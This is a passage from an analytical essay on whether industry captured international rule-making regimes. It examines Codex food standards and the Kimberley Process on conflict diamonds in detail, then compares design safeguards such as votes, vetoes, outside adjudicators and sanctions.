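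Codex members had the same dispute over zilpaterol, another growth promoter. In 2012 the EU opposed even asking the expert committee to assess the drug, arguing that the EU would block consensus later anyway. FAO's legal counsel advised that Codex needed predictable procedures and that the drug met the usual criteria, so the assessment went ahead. In 2023 the Commission adopted limits by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023). China said the vote had "undermined the principle of consensus", and the EU said it would not accept meat produced with the drug.

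Producers do not always get the standard they want, even with strong allies. Limits for rBST, a synthetic growth hormone given to cattle, reached the final step in 1995 but had still not been adopted in 2012. The United States maintained that the science was sufficient and no safety issue remained. Opponents cited animal welfare and possible antibiotic resistance, and the Commission sent the question back for another scientific review.

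### Labels without a panel

Front-of-pack labels are the symbols or short messages that tell shoppers at a glance how healthy a product is. Some countries require warnings, such as "high in sugar". Researchers have studied which designs work, and Shats, Berasi and colleagues (2025), in *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling*, consider the evidence for mandatory labels with symbols and colours to be clear. FAO and the WHO can also call expert meetings on nutrition. But the labelling committee had no finding comparable to a residue limit, so delegates could disagree without having to explain what was wrong with the science. They argued about the purpose of a label as much as about its effects.

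Attendance probably matters more in those circumstances. Boatwright and colleagues found that commercial participants favoured positive messages such as "low in salt", opposed "high in" warnings and asked for exemptions for sports foods and baby foods. Public health groups wanted simple labels that would reduce confusion and prevent inappropriate marketing. The study shows who attended and what they argued, but not whether the industry's arguments determined the final wording.

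The guidelines the Commission adopted in November 2021 do not seem to have stopped governments from introducing front-of-pack labels. Shats and colleagues report that at least 40 countries had some form of front-of-pack label by mid-2025, and that mandatory warnings were gaining ground. Governments introduced such labels despite legal and trade threats from the food industry and its allies.

Those threats are one reason the wording of Codex guidance matters even when it requires nothing. At the WTO, critics of national schemes had already complained that no recognised body had issued guidance on best practice. Guidance that clearly endorsed warning labels would help a government defend them. Guidance that merely permits many designs leaves the government free to choose but gives it much less help when somebody challenges its choice.

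Labelling rules can be based on science when the question is narrow enough. In July 2026 the Commission adopted guidelines on precautionary allergen labels, such as "may contain nuts", which use reference doses to determine when a warning is needed. Thailand objected that this might be impractical for small businesses. That disagreement concerns a specific figure and the cost of testing for it, and didn't require anyone to decide what makes a diet healthy.

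Industry might also benefit when proposals never become standards. In 2024 the labelling committee forwarded only one of several proposals for new work, on labelling in emergencies, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *CCFL48/ Three key texts forwarded to CAC47*. It did not forward proposals on alcoholic drinks, sustainability claims and a definition of "added sugar". Brewers and confectioners may well have been relieved, but so may governments with large drinks or sugar industries, and we cannot tell who stopped a proposal from the fact that it failed. Two years later the Commission discussed ultra-processed foods at length without starting any work on them. The WHO expects to publish its own guideline on those foods in 2028.

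### Do governments alone decide?

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?* says that observers contribute views and technical knowledge, while members' delegations, nominated by high-level government authorities, take the final decisions. This describes the rules correctly but omits that the delegations include people from the industry, whom Codex counts as part of a government. Boatwright and colleagues found at least four cases in which a government's chosen delegate to the infant-food committee was a food industry representative attending alone, with nobody from the government there to disagree.

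The same study lists which countries took which side on labelling formula, and whether their delegations included anyone from industry. Of the 21 delegations listed as having at least one industry member, the researchers classed the positions of 15 as commercial and 6 as favouring public health. Of the 20 listed as having none, they classed the positions of 8 as commercial and 12 as favouring public health.

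The difference is considerable, but the advisers may not have caused it. Countries that export a lot of milk powder have their own trade interests and more dairy companies to draw advisers from. New Zealand would probably defend its dairy exports whoever was in its delegation. There are also exceptions to the pattern. Norway and Switzerland brought industry members and supported the health side, while the EU brought none and opposed some of the restrictions.

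Pereira calls national delegations "easy targets for industry capture" and proposes that each government keep a public file on every draft standard, naming its delegates and the interests it has consulted. Pereira also argues that governments should include consumer representatives in their delegations, although this would be expensive. Neither change needs a vote in Codex, because each country decides whom to send. Belgium, Finland, Singapore, South Africa, Sweden and Zimbabwe all attended the infant-food committee regularly between 2009 and 2019 without bringing anyone from the private sector.

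## What did observer seats achieve in the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds?

The diamond industry, like the food industry at Codex, has only an observer seat in the Kimberley Process. Any one government can block a decision there, whereas Codex can settle a dispute by majority vote. Since about late 2017, the industry has asked for a wider ban on diamonds linked to violence, but governments have still not agreed on one.

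### How the scheme began

In the 1990s, rebel movements in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly by selling rough diamonds. The UN Security Council restricted the trade. The sanctions neither kept the stones out of the legitimate market nor ended the fighting, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002). Campaigners helped turn public outrage into negotiations. Jeweller's *Kimberley Process critics highlight structural flaws* credits the human rights organisation Global Witness with a key role in establishing the Kimberley Process.

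Producing countries had their own reason to act, since customers who associated diamonds with war might stop buying them. The founding text warns of damage to the legitimate diamond trade, which many developing countries depend on. Southern African producers met in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000, according to the Kimberley Process website. Importing countries, diamond companies and campaign groups joined the talks. Ministers established the scheme at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, and it took effect in 2003.

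The agreement defines conflict diamonds narrowly, as stones that finance rebels or their allies. Stones from a mine where soldiers shoot trespassers do not count if the soldiers serve a recognised government.

### From the mine to the cutter

Suppose a dealer in Sierra Leone sells a parcel of rough diamonds to a trader in Antwerp. The dealer has to export it through a government office, which verifies the source, seals the diamonds in a tamper-resistant container and issues a certificate, according to the Responsible Jewellery Council's *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme and WDC SoW RJC Guidance*. The certificate has a unique number and lists the country of origin, weight in carats, value in US dollars, exporter and importer.

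In Antwerp, a Belgian office checks that the seal is unbroken and that the contents match the certificate. EU law lets the office open every container or choose which to open based on risk. The office confirms the import within ten working days if the shipment passes, and detains the shipment if it fails. It can release a shipment that failed because of an honest mistake once the mistake is corrected.

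The Antwerp trader may then mix these stones with others from Botswana and Canada and sell the lot to a cutter in India. The new parcel needs a new certificate, but a certificate for stones of mixed origin does not have to name the countries they came from. The scheme covers only rough diamonds, so it no longer applies once the cutter starts work.

Participants must also prevent any trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. The governments that negotiated this ban represented practically all international trade in rough diamonds, so a country that stays out has almost nobody to sell to legally. The founding text only recommends what each participant "should" do, but national laws make it compulsory. The EU regulation prohibits imports without a certificate and requires member states to set penalties that leave offenders with no profit. Traders are therefore legally bound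 by rules that their representatives had no vote on.

The industry added its own system of warranties. Each seller of rough diamonds states on the invoice that the stones are not conflict diamonds, based on personal knowledge or the supplier's written guarantees. EU law gives these guarantees some legal weight. A trade organisation can apply for official listing if its members give the guarantees, keep records for at least three years and have an independent auditor certify them. The organisation must also expel serious offenders and publicise their expulsion. An exporter who belongs to a listed organisation may then be able to prove that a parcel entered the EU lawfully just by signing a declaration.

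Each warranty relies on the one before it, so if the first seller lied, every later seller can repeat the false claim in good faith.

### What observers can and cannot do

Observers include the World Diamond Council (WDC), which represents the industry, and the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, which represents campaign groups, most of them African. They have no firm right to attend plenary meetings, because under the founding text participants only "intend to invite" such groups. Only governments, and the EU as a single participant, can propose changes to the text, and every change needs consensus. If participants cannot reach consensus, the chair holds consultations, but no rule allows a vote.

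Observers have more to do below the plenary. They are active in working groups and review teams, according to IMPACT's *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017). The founding text provided only for review missions by other governments or their representatives, and only with the consent of the country under review. But at the 2003 plenary in Sun City, South Africa, participants agreed on a peer review system that also includes industry and civil society, according to the World Diamond Council's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*.

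An observer can run part of a negotiation. Kele Mafole of the WDC chaired the subgroup that worked on a new definition of conflict diamonds. In its closing remarks to the 2025 plenary, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process*, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition thanked Mafole for helping to bring the coalition's language on "systematic or widespread violence" close to consensus after more than eight years of effort. This was an achievement for both observers, although the governments never adopted the text.

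### How much did conflict diamonds decline?

Conflict diamonds fell from 15 per cent of the market in the 1990s to 1 per cent today, according to the scheme's own figures, cited in *Sunk* (2025) by the trade news site IDEX Online. South Africa's minerals minister claimed in 2013 that 99 per cent of traded diamonds were conflict-free, according to SAnews' *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013). Critics are wary of such figures. *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, published jointly by the Belgian research institute IPIS, the coalition and IMPACT, puts the present share at "allegedly less than 1%". Any estimate involves a good deal of guesswork because smugglers do not report their sales.

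Even if the decline was as large as the scheme claims, certification may not have caused it. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, before the scheme took effect. Yet Feriel Zerouki, then president of the WDC, told The Times in an interview quoted by Jeweller that diamonds no longer pay for wars in those countries because the Kimberley Process intervened. Certification may have made it harder for rebels to start again, and governments may have tightened their controls during the negotiations, but neither effect would show that the scheme ended the wars.

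The Kimberley Process's definition of conflict diamonds also keeps their official share low, at about 1 per cent. Since 2003, IPIS writes, the Process has officially identified conflict diamonds in only two situations, in Côte d'Ivoire in roughly the second half of the 2000s and in the Central African Republic from 2013 until 2024. The EU wants the term to cover diamonds linked to armed conflict or widespread violence by states. EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, puts Russia's share of world diamond production at around one third and says that these stones fund the war against Ukraine. If Russian diamonds counted, the official share of conflict diamonds would rise to roughly a third.

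The trade ban worked poorly in the two official cases. According to IPIS, participants stopped only a handful of shipments, and hundreds of thousands of carats from the two countries still reached the market. The coalition says the embargo on the Central African Republic fuelled smuggling and violence because it lacked strong supporting measures. In 2019 governments made the arrangements there more flexible and shifted responsibility for checking a stone's origin to importers in the trading centres, according to the trade publication Rapaport. The Kimberley Process fully readmitted the country in November 2024.

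### Marange and the campaigners who left

Zimbabwe's Marange diamond fields exposed the gap in the definition of conflict diamonds. IPIS's June 2019 statement *Kimberley Process must progress reform talks on diamond violence* accused state security forces in Zimbabwe and Angola of atrocities to clear land for large-scale mining. Because governments, not rebels, were responsible, the stones did not count as conflict diamonds. The Kimberley Process could still check whether Zimbabwe's export controls met its minimum standards, a narrower question than whether soldiers had attacked people.

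Omar (2010) reports in *Zimbabwe Diamonds Fail to Get Conflict-Free Approval* that a June 2010 meeting ended in stalemate over whether to approve the export of millions of carats from Zimbabwe, which threatened to sell them anyway. The following March, the scheme's Congolese chair, Mathieu Yamba, allowed exports from Marange with immediate effect. Under the founding text, a chair is to consult when consensus fails, and the text does not mention a power to decide alone. According to Rukuni (2011), in *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist*, the United States responded by threatening action against anyone who bought the stones, because a major partner in the mines, the Zimbabwe Mining Development Corporation, was under American sanctions. One government could thus still deter buyers, but through its own sanctions rather than the Kimberley Process.

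Global Witness gave up its observer seat the same year. IMPACT, another founding member, left at the December 2017 plenary in Brisbane and published its paper on "false consumer confidence" that month.

Observers have no veto, so leaving is their most forceful protest. It hurts the scheme because jewellers want to tell customers that campaigners helped to create it and still watch over it. But an organisation that leaves cannot repeat the protest, and it no longer sees the drafts or joins the review visits. Neither departure persuaded governments to widen the definition of conflict diamonds. IPIS said in 2017 that it would reconsider its position in the coalition, but it stayed. The coalition has since protested more mildly by walking out of a meeting and calling the Kimberley Process "paralysed", according to Jeweller's *Diamonds on Call*.

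### The attempts to change the definition

The coalition began calling for a wider definition of conflict diamonds in 2010. The WDC joined the call around the end of 2017, and in 2018 Canada submitted a proposal that covered public security forces as well as private armed groups, and forced labour as well as violence.

Governments considered a broader definition of conflict diamonds at the New Delhi plenary in November 2019, at the end of a three-year review. Adopting it required the agreement of all 55 participants, representing 82 countries, and they failed to agree. Many African governments worried about their sovereignty. According to IPIS, even those with clean records had little reason to support the change, because countries such as Botswana market their diamonds as free of abuse and benefit from the contrast. The civil society coalition called the meeting a "sad and surreal spectacle".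 The WDC's president, Stephane Fischler, called the result a missed opportunity, but Graff's *KP again can't agree on 'conflict,' eases restrictions on CAR* reports that he welcomed the fact that African countries had debated human rights at all.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made agreement harder. That year Fischler's successor, Edward Asscher, told delegates that failure was "not an option", according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*, but they again failed to agree. The UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024) later accused Russia of abusing the consensus rule to block any discussion of the war's implications for the diamond trade.

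In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, a group of producing countries, proposed its own wording. By the November plenary in Dubai, the draft under discussion covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and "other non-state actors". It also recognised mining communities as people the scheme should protect. The World Diamond Council (WDC), which says it led three years of drafting, strongly backed the draft.

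Six participants rejected the African proposal: Australia, Canada, the EU, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025), in the American trade magazine JCK, reports that they wanted the definition to include violence by states. The Northern Miner's *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamonds* (2025) reports that the proposal already covered state-sponsored violence, but this is hard to reconcile with the World Diamond Council's summary or with the reason for the split. The vote partly reversed the roles of 2019, as African governments now supported a reform and Western governments that had long asked for one rejected it as too weak.

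Both sides presented the blockage in the way that suited them. In *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*, the scheme's chair, Bin Sulayem (2025), blamed four participants at a ministerial meeting and contrasted them with 30 supporters. IDEX Online counted 32 dissenting countries because it counted the EU's 27 members individually. Thirty participants would be only about half of the membership, which stood at 60 a year later, so many governments seem not to have openly backed either side.

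The coalition sided with the six on substance. Its coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, thought leaving out abuses by governments would lower standards. But the coalition refused to blame one group. It said vetoes had come "from all sides", since African countries, Russia and their allies, for their part, would not accept the wording on states. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, told JCK that the attempt to agree on a new definition had been hopeless from the start, because the EU would never accept one in a scheme that certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free.

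The 2026 plenary, again in New Delhi, ended on 4 December without agreement on the definition. The WDC's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, had opened the week by asking for a decision instead of another three-year review. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that VanderLinden will ask Ghana, which chairs the scheme in 2027, to take up the issue. According to the coalition, participants could not even agree whether to acknowledge concerns about Russian diamonds. As in 2025, the meeting ended without a communiqué.

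Participants did adopt four administrative decisions, on the secretariat's funding and budget, on what to do when there is no vice-chair, and on Armenia as chair for 2028. This is a little better than in 2025, when they left Dubai without agreeing on a chair for the following year. The consensus rule lets any government veto routine business too. Israel had blocked Qatar's bid for the chair, and South Africa objected when the United Arab Emirates offered to continue for a third year.

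### Reviews, secrecy and money

Under the present definition of conflict diamonds, the scheme depends on governments checking one another, which IPIS considers its central weakness. A government wants buyers to trust its certificates, so it has a strong reason to play down smuggling and poor controls, and its reviewers know they will be reviewed too. IPIS finds that reviews have become infrequent and shallow, with little follow-up. The coalition told the 2025 plenary that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit and that others did not submit annual reports.

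The 2026 figures suggest that the first complaint still holds. Participants submitted 54 of the 60 annual reports due for 2025, but the monitoring group finalised only six review visit reports, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). At six a year, each participant would face a review about once a decade.

The results are also hard for outsiders to see. Under the founding text, review reports go to a restricted part of the scheme's website, and governments and observers are asked to keep discussions of compliance strictly confidential. Merket told Jeweller that observers may not reveal the positions governments take in meetings, so "everyone can use this veto power without having to be accountable for it". Campaigners have to accept these limits on publicity as a condition of their seat, whereas the ILO relies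 on publicity to put pressure on governments that break its conventions.

Secrecy has not been complete, since the EU publicly defended its position in 2025 and trade journalists named the other objectors. The secrecy rule mainly protects governments that would be embarrassed to explain their vetoes, because a government that is proud of its veto will explain it anyway.

The two observers have equal formal rights but unequal resources. A plan for a multi-donor fund to help support participation by all three groups stalled at the 2019 plenary, according to IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019). IPIS provides the civil society coalition with logistical support, and its *Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition* names IcSP, an EU peace and stability fund, as the funder. The campaigners therefore depend on the EU, which is a party to the dispute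 over Russia. This does not explain their position, though, because in 2018 they were already supporting talks on Canada's proposal, which referred to public security forces.

Criticism can also be risky. IPIS reports intimidation of civil society groups in many member countries and within the Kimberley Process. In the closing speech of the 2025 plenary, the chair, Bin Sulayem, read out a complaint from Letšeng Diamonds, a mining company in Lesotho, about a video shown by the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition. The company said that the coalition had not consulted local officials and had failed to disclose that a person in the video faced criminal charges. If so, the complaint was fair. But the chair used the closing speech to air a single company's objections, and the full letter was placed in the scheme's library without being made public. At the same meeting, the coalition protested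 that some participants were trying to reduce its role in oversight.

### Does the industry share the blame?

The record since 2017 is poor evidence that the industry captured the Kimberley Process. The industry's association wanted a wider definition of conflict diamonds but lost to governments in 2019, 2025 and 2026. An industry might publicly support a reform because others are sure to block it, but the association also spent three years working on the text, which makes it unlikely that its support was a pretence.

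However, the redefinition the WDC supported in 2025 left out violence by states. Parker (2025), in *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*, quotes Zerouki's argument that the scheme cannot "reach into sovereign decisions and State actions" because it is neither a political nor a security body. That may be realistic, since governments hold the vetoes. The redefinition would also have let companies advertise a stricter standard while still buying from mines that government forces protect.

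In some countries the government and the industry are hard to separate. The state-owned company Alrosa dominates diamond mining in Russia, and a state corporation was a partner at Marange. These firms do not need the WDC to speak for them, because the governments that own them can veto any decision. This resembles the Codex delegations that include company employees, except that here the government itself has a commercial interest in the outcome.

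Campaigners more directly accuse some traders of profiting from abuses that the WDC wants to ban. Concerns about abuse lower the price of rough stones, and IPIS cited industry insiders who said that certain Indian traders bought such stones cheaply, knowing that polishing would hide their origin. In April 2019 an official of India's gem export council spoke of buying directly from Zimbabwe at "discounted rates" so that smaller firms could "maximise profits". The council did not confirm the statement.

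IPIS adds that the scheme places the whole burden of proof on governments. It does not require companies to undergo independent audits, publish the results or report on their compliance, all of which international guidance on minerals from conflict areas recommends. The EU's listed trade organisations are a partial exception, because their members must have an auditor check their records. But listing is voluntary, and the industry proposed this kind of self-regulation during the original negotiations. Campaign groups also took part in those negotiations, and IPIS describes the result as a temporary compromise that governments were supposed to improve.

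The WDC replies that the companies' standards are stricter than the governments'. In 2019 it reported that a handful of large mining companies produced about 95 per cent of rough diamonds by value, and that almost all of them had compliance systems stricter than the scheme requires, according to Engineering News' *KP plenary fails to reach consensus on strengthened scope*. This defends mining companies better than it defends traders, who buy, mix and resell the stones afterwards. The remaining 5 per cent may also matter more than its value suggests, since IPIS considers government guarantees least realistic in countries where many people dig for diamonds by hand.

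The WDC's own warranties are a better answer. It expanded them in 2018 to refer to human rights, labour rights, corruption and money laundering, and they now cover polished stones as well as rough ones, according to the Israeli Diamond Industry's *The Kimberley Process*. Governments endorsed the new version at the same 2019 plenary that rejected a wider definition of conflict diamonds. The WDC could also require its members to publish independent audits, and no government could veto that.

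## Which designs bound firms without being captured?

ICANN binds companies most directly, and the ILO has the clearest record of employers losing votes they cared about. The public record does not show that industry captured any of the four regimes in the strict sense, although there is less evidence either way for ICANN.

| | Who votes | How rules reach firms | Countervailing group | Who pays for participation | Who settles disputes | Result on the capture tests |
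|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Governments (50%), employers (25%), workers (25%) | National law, in states that ratify | Unions, with as many votes as employers | Each state pays for its delegates by default | Supervisory committees; the ICJ on what a treaty means | Employers lost on platform software and on the court referral, but stalled supervision on strikes |
| ICANN | Companies and users on the council, then the board | Contracts | Commercial and noncommercial users | Mostly the participants, with some help from ICANN | Independent panels and courts | Industry can veto new duties; no proven shift in its favour, but no clear defeats either |
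| Codex | Governments | National law, under pressure from WTO rules | Consumer and health groups, as observers | The participants, with a trust fund for poorer countries | A vote of governments; the WTO if a trade dispute follows | Companies dominated attendance but lost on protein and sugar in formula |
| Kimberley Process | Governments, each with a veto | National import and export law | Campaign groups, as observers | The participants; EU money supports the campaigners | Nobody; the chair can only consult | Industry failed three times to get a wider definition; checks on traders are weak |

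The four cases differ in too many ways to tell which feature caused their different outcomes. A change within one regime is better evidence because most of the regime's other features stay the same.

### An organised opponent with equal rights

The ILO's unions are the strongest counterweight to firms in any of the four regimes. They have as many votes as employers, and when employers stalled the supervision of the right to strike, the workers' group asked for the dispute to go to court. At ICANN, noncommercial users won changes to the first policy on trademark disputes despite having little money.

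But equal rights are neither necessary nor sufficient. Health groups at Codex had no vote and far fewer people in the room than the industry, yet the committee set limits on sugar and protein that formula makers had opposed. In the Kimberley Process, campaigners and the industry hold the same kind of seat, but the campaigners still have not got the definition they want.

The years after Marange come close to a natural experiment on whether the balance between the industry and campaigner observers mattered. Campaigners began calling for a wider definition of conflict diamonds in 2010, without the industry's support. They then lost Global Witness in 2011 and IMPACT in 2017, which weakened them. Around the time IMPACT left, the industry's association dropped its opposition and joined the call. Governments failed to agree on a wider definition throughout. The balance between the two observers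 seems to have mattered little because neither had a vote, and equal rights help an opponent only in the body that makes the decision.

A much larger sample supports the same conclusion. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviews 40 multistakeholder initiatives, which set mostly voluntary standards on matters such as palm oil, timber and factory conditions. Of those that disclose the members of their main decision-making body, 98 per cent include both industry and civil society. The review nevertheless concludes that the initiatives have failed to protect people from abuses by companies, which suggests that giving industry's opponents a seat is not enough.

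MSI Integrity gives several reasons why campaign groups struggled to win reforms. They have less money and fewer technical staff than companies, and they often disagree among themselves. They also need a majority or a consensus for every reform, while a company that likes the existing rules only has to delay. Some groups gave up and withdrew, which left companies with more influence than before.

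The people at risk are mostly absent from governing bodies too. Only 13 per cent of the initiatives give affected people, such as farm workers or communities near mines, a seat, and none gives them a majority. Street vendors and home-based workers have a similar complaint about the ILO, where unions have equal votes but may not represent them.

The review is limited as evidence about capture, because a scheme can fail to protect anyone for lack of money, without any company having steered it. The evidence of effects is also thin, since only 5 of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their impact on affected people in the previous five years. This better supports the claim that the schemes are unproven than the claim that they don't work. *Rethinking MSIs*, a later response from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, where the research began, argues in its title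 against burying such initiatives too soon.

### Too few votes to block a decision

Employers cannot block an ILO convention without help from governments, and in 2026 they failed to keep rules on management by software out of the treaty on platform work. But in 2012 the employers' group was able to stop the standards committee from examining any cases, because employers and workers both had to agree on the list of cases.

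This is probably the most useful comparison within any of the four regimes, because the organisation and the group were the same and the main difference was the decision rule, although the subject differed too. A small share of the votes is a safeguard only where people vote. An organisation can limit industry to a quarter of its assembly and still give it a veto if members have an informal habit of agreeing the agenda first.

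Some vetoes have done little visible harm. Shipowners can block changes to the Maritime Labour Convention, and registries and registrars can block new duties at ICANN, but both sets of rules have continued to develop. Keeping an industry's vote share low therefore matters most when the industry would rather have no rule.

An industry without votes can still get its way through states. Russia can speak for its state-owned diamond company without the World Diamond Council. *Towards a legal theory of capture*, an article on the European Union and economic actors, argues that capture depends on control and on whether lawmakers have come to rely on companies, not on how far companies are present. On that view, counting industry's votes may miss a government's dependence on a mining company's revenue.

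The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which finances health programmes, has gone further than the ILO in limiting the weight of business. The private sector has one of 20 votes on its board. As the Global Fund (2022) sets out in its bylaws, those votes fall into two groups of ten:

- eight donor seats, the private-sector seat and a seat for private foundations
- seven seats for developing countries, two for NGOs, and one for an NGO representative who lives with HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria

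The board tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, any voting member can call for a vote. A motion then needs two thirds of the members present in each group. When all ten members of a group are present, seven must vote in favor, so four can block the motion. The private-sector member therefore needs three allies among the donors and the foundation to block it. The NGOs and affected communities, voting together, need one more ally in their own group.

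A drug maker could gain from Global Fund grants that favour its own products. According to the Fund's *Board* page, the private sector's member runs Goodbye Malaria, and the alternate is an executive at the drug maker Merck who leads its policy work on infectious diseases, including HIV treatment. But the private sector cannot direct the money with one vote in ten, and an independent panel of experts reviews the applications for funding.

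GCERF, a smaller fund that supports local work against violent extremism, uses much the same design. Its *Bylaws* (2015) give the private sector and foundations one shared seat on a board of at most 15 voting members. Neither fund shows how to bind firms, because both hand out money and regulate nobody. They do show how to give companies a say in decisions without a veto, though companies have little reason to want a veto in these funds.

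### An outside adjudicator

The ILO's referral to the International Court of Justice settled a question that employers and workers had argued about since 1989. In 2026, employers lost the argument that the right to strike might not exist. The Court did not restore supervision, since the standards committee had gone back to examining cases in 2013, ten years before the referral. Nobody yet knows whether the committee will draw conclusions about strikes again.

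The route to court is also slow and rarely used. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice* describes the opinion as a historic moment in labour law, and the referral that led to it was only the second of its kind in the ILO's history. The workers needed 11 years to get a majority for the referral and then waited another two and a half years for the opinion.

Employers have a serious objection to outside adjudication. The IOE argued that the referral set a precedent for external bodies to introduce interpretations the drafters never intended, and that it made obligations under ratified conventions less predictable. A company or government that fears a court will later widen a rule has a reason to refuse it. This problem would be greatest in a new regime that still needs industry's consent.

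In 2016, the Empowered Community, which can go to court, replaced the US Commerce Department as ICANN's supervisor. The disputes that Bekele lists do not show the obligations of registries and registrars loosening afterwards, as we would expect if the threat from Washington had been what restrained them.

That is weak evidence, though, because the council has no say over prices, where registries have the most to gain, and ICANN's board has paused the reviews that might have revealed a problem. The change of supervisor therefore neither supports nor refutes the case for an adjudicator.

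Adjudicators can fail because they are too expensive to use, as ICANN's reviews are for users' groups. But having no adjudicator is worse. When the Kimberley Process chair allowed exports from Marange without consensus in 2011, opponents had no independent body to appeal to.

Codex shows that a strong outside adjudicator makes it more worthwhile for an industry to capture the body that writes the rules. Under the WTO agreements, an exporter that persuades both Codex and its own government can use a Codex standard to challenge a stricter law abroad. An outside adjudicator enforces the rules it has, including any that an industry has shaped.

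### Science kept apart from negotiation

Codex debates about drug residues start from an expert panel's findings. Debates about front-of-pack labels have no comparable starting point, so officials who disagreed with companies could not cite a number that an independent body had already calculated.

The contrast between the two tracks is only suggestive, because companies had more reason to attend the meetings on labels. A warning label may affect thousands of products, while a residue limit affects one drug. The results are also mixed. Meat exporters got the ractopamine limits they wanted, with the panel's support, while at least 40 countries have introduced front-of-pack labels despite threats from industry. Separating science from negotiation prevents a company from changing the finding by sending more people to the meeting, but it does not make rules stricter.

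The ILO also separates expert judgment from bargaining, although its experts assess law instead of toxicology. Because its Committee of Experts was independent, it could keep writing about strikes despite the employers' blockade. But it could not make the standards committee use its findings, and for years that committee drew no conclusions from them.

Choosing experts involves a trade-off between competence and control that rules cannot remove. In *The governor's dilemma*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues argue that every governing body relies on agents to do some of its work, that competent agents are hard to control because the body needs what they contribute, and that tighter control makes them less competent. At Codex, the scientists who know most about a veterinary drug may have worked with its manufacturer, so excluding them to protect the panel's independence also loses their knowledge.

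Science can also be used to disguise a political choice, such as how much risk to accept. If negotiators treat a panel's estimate as the whole answer, they hand that choice to unelected experts, and companies then have a strong incentive to influence those experts.

### A sanction firms cannot avoid

A registry that loses its place in the root zone has almost nothing left to sell. Diamond traders are in a similar position, since nearly every country that buys rough stones requires a Kimberley certificate. Most of the schemes in the 2020 review have no comparable leverage over their members.

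According to MSI Integrity, members that do not want to deal with an abuse sometimes leave. Most of the initiatives don't require unannounced audits. Only half of those that monitor compliance publish their monitoring reports online. Eighteen have the power to discipline members, but only 11 of these list the members they have suspended or expelled. A company can therefore improve its reputation by joining without much risk of losing that benefit.

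The weakness is common to many schemes of this kind. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) maps them on a "governance triangle" whose corners are states, firms and NGOs. A scheme's position depends on how much each takes part in running it. The triangle has seven zones. A single actor dominates each of the three corner zones, two actors share each of the three zones between corners, and all three have a significant role in the central zone.

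Firms, NGOs or both run most of the newer schemes, and states play a modest role. The standards are voluntary, partly because private bodies have no authority to make binding law. For the most part, business has also vigorously resisted mandatory rules on labour, human rights and the environment.

*International regulation without international government* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) distinguishes the ILO, which seems to belong at the centre of the triangle, from the newer three-way schemes there. Those schemes admit a wider range of participants, have more fluid procedures, and address voluntary standards directly to firms. The ILO has fixed groups and writes treaties for states. ICANN fits neither description, because its rules are compulsory and address firms directly.

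The triangle is useful for showing who takes part in a regime, but it is a poor guide to who can block a decision. The Kimberley Process involves governments, industry and campaigners, much as the ILO does, but the most important fact about it is that only governments can block decisions.

Abbott and Snidal do not think private schemes can replace governments. They want states and international organisations to act as "orchestrators", which support good private schemes and sometimes use public authority to direct them. The EU's official listing of diamond trade associations is an example.

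National law turned the Kimberley Process's recommendations into duties. *Conflict Diamonds*, a law review article written while the scheme was taking shape, describes an American bill that mostly set up mechanisms to apply the Kimberley policies and added penalties for violations. In all four regimes, the sanction came from national law or, at ICANN, from control of something companies could not do without, rather than from industry's seat.

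A sanction does not prevent capture, and it may even attract it. A company that dislikes an optional rule can stay out, but if the rule is compulsory, the company has to influence its content instead. An established firm may also find that a compulsory rule keeps out competitors. Even a strong sanction binds firms to very little if the rule it enforces is narrow. Traders faced nearly the same certificate requirement before and after soldiers attacked people in Marange, but the definition of conflict diamonds did not cover those attacks.

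MSI Integrity prefers programmes that workers design and that put legally enforceable standards into companies' contracts. These programmes combine an organised opponent with a sanction, which fits the record of the four regimes better than either safeguard alone. Its review treats them as a promising alternative but does not test them as deeply as the 40 initiatives.

### Other explanations

The regimes may have escaped capture for reasons that have little to do with design, such as an industry wanting the rules. Abbott and Snidal distinguish coordination problems from prisoner's dilemmas. In a coordination problem, everyone gains from following the same standard, so it needs little enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all complied, but each firm gains by cheating while the others comply.

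When two shipowners compete on the same route, agreeing on a labour certificate that every port accepts is a coordination problem, because both save trouble and neither gains from inventing its own. Paying to bring home the crew of a failed voyage is different, because an owner who abandons the crew saves money and can undercut the other. A regime that has handled only coordination problems has not proved that it can handle the second kind.

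Commercial interest explains a good deal at ICANN, where registries and registrars all need one reliable root, and it helps explain why the diamond industry wanted certification. It explains the industries' defeats much less well. At the ILO, platform companies did not want a treaty that covered their software, and at Codex, formula makers had asked for more sugar and less protein than they got. Those decisions are better evidence that the two bodies' designs can bind firms than any rule that companies welcomed.

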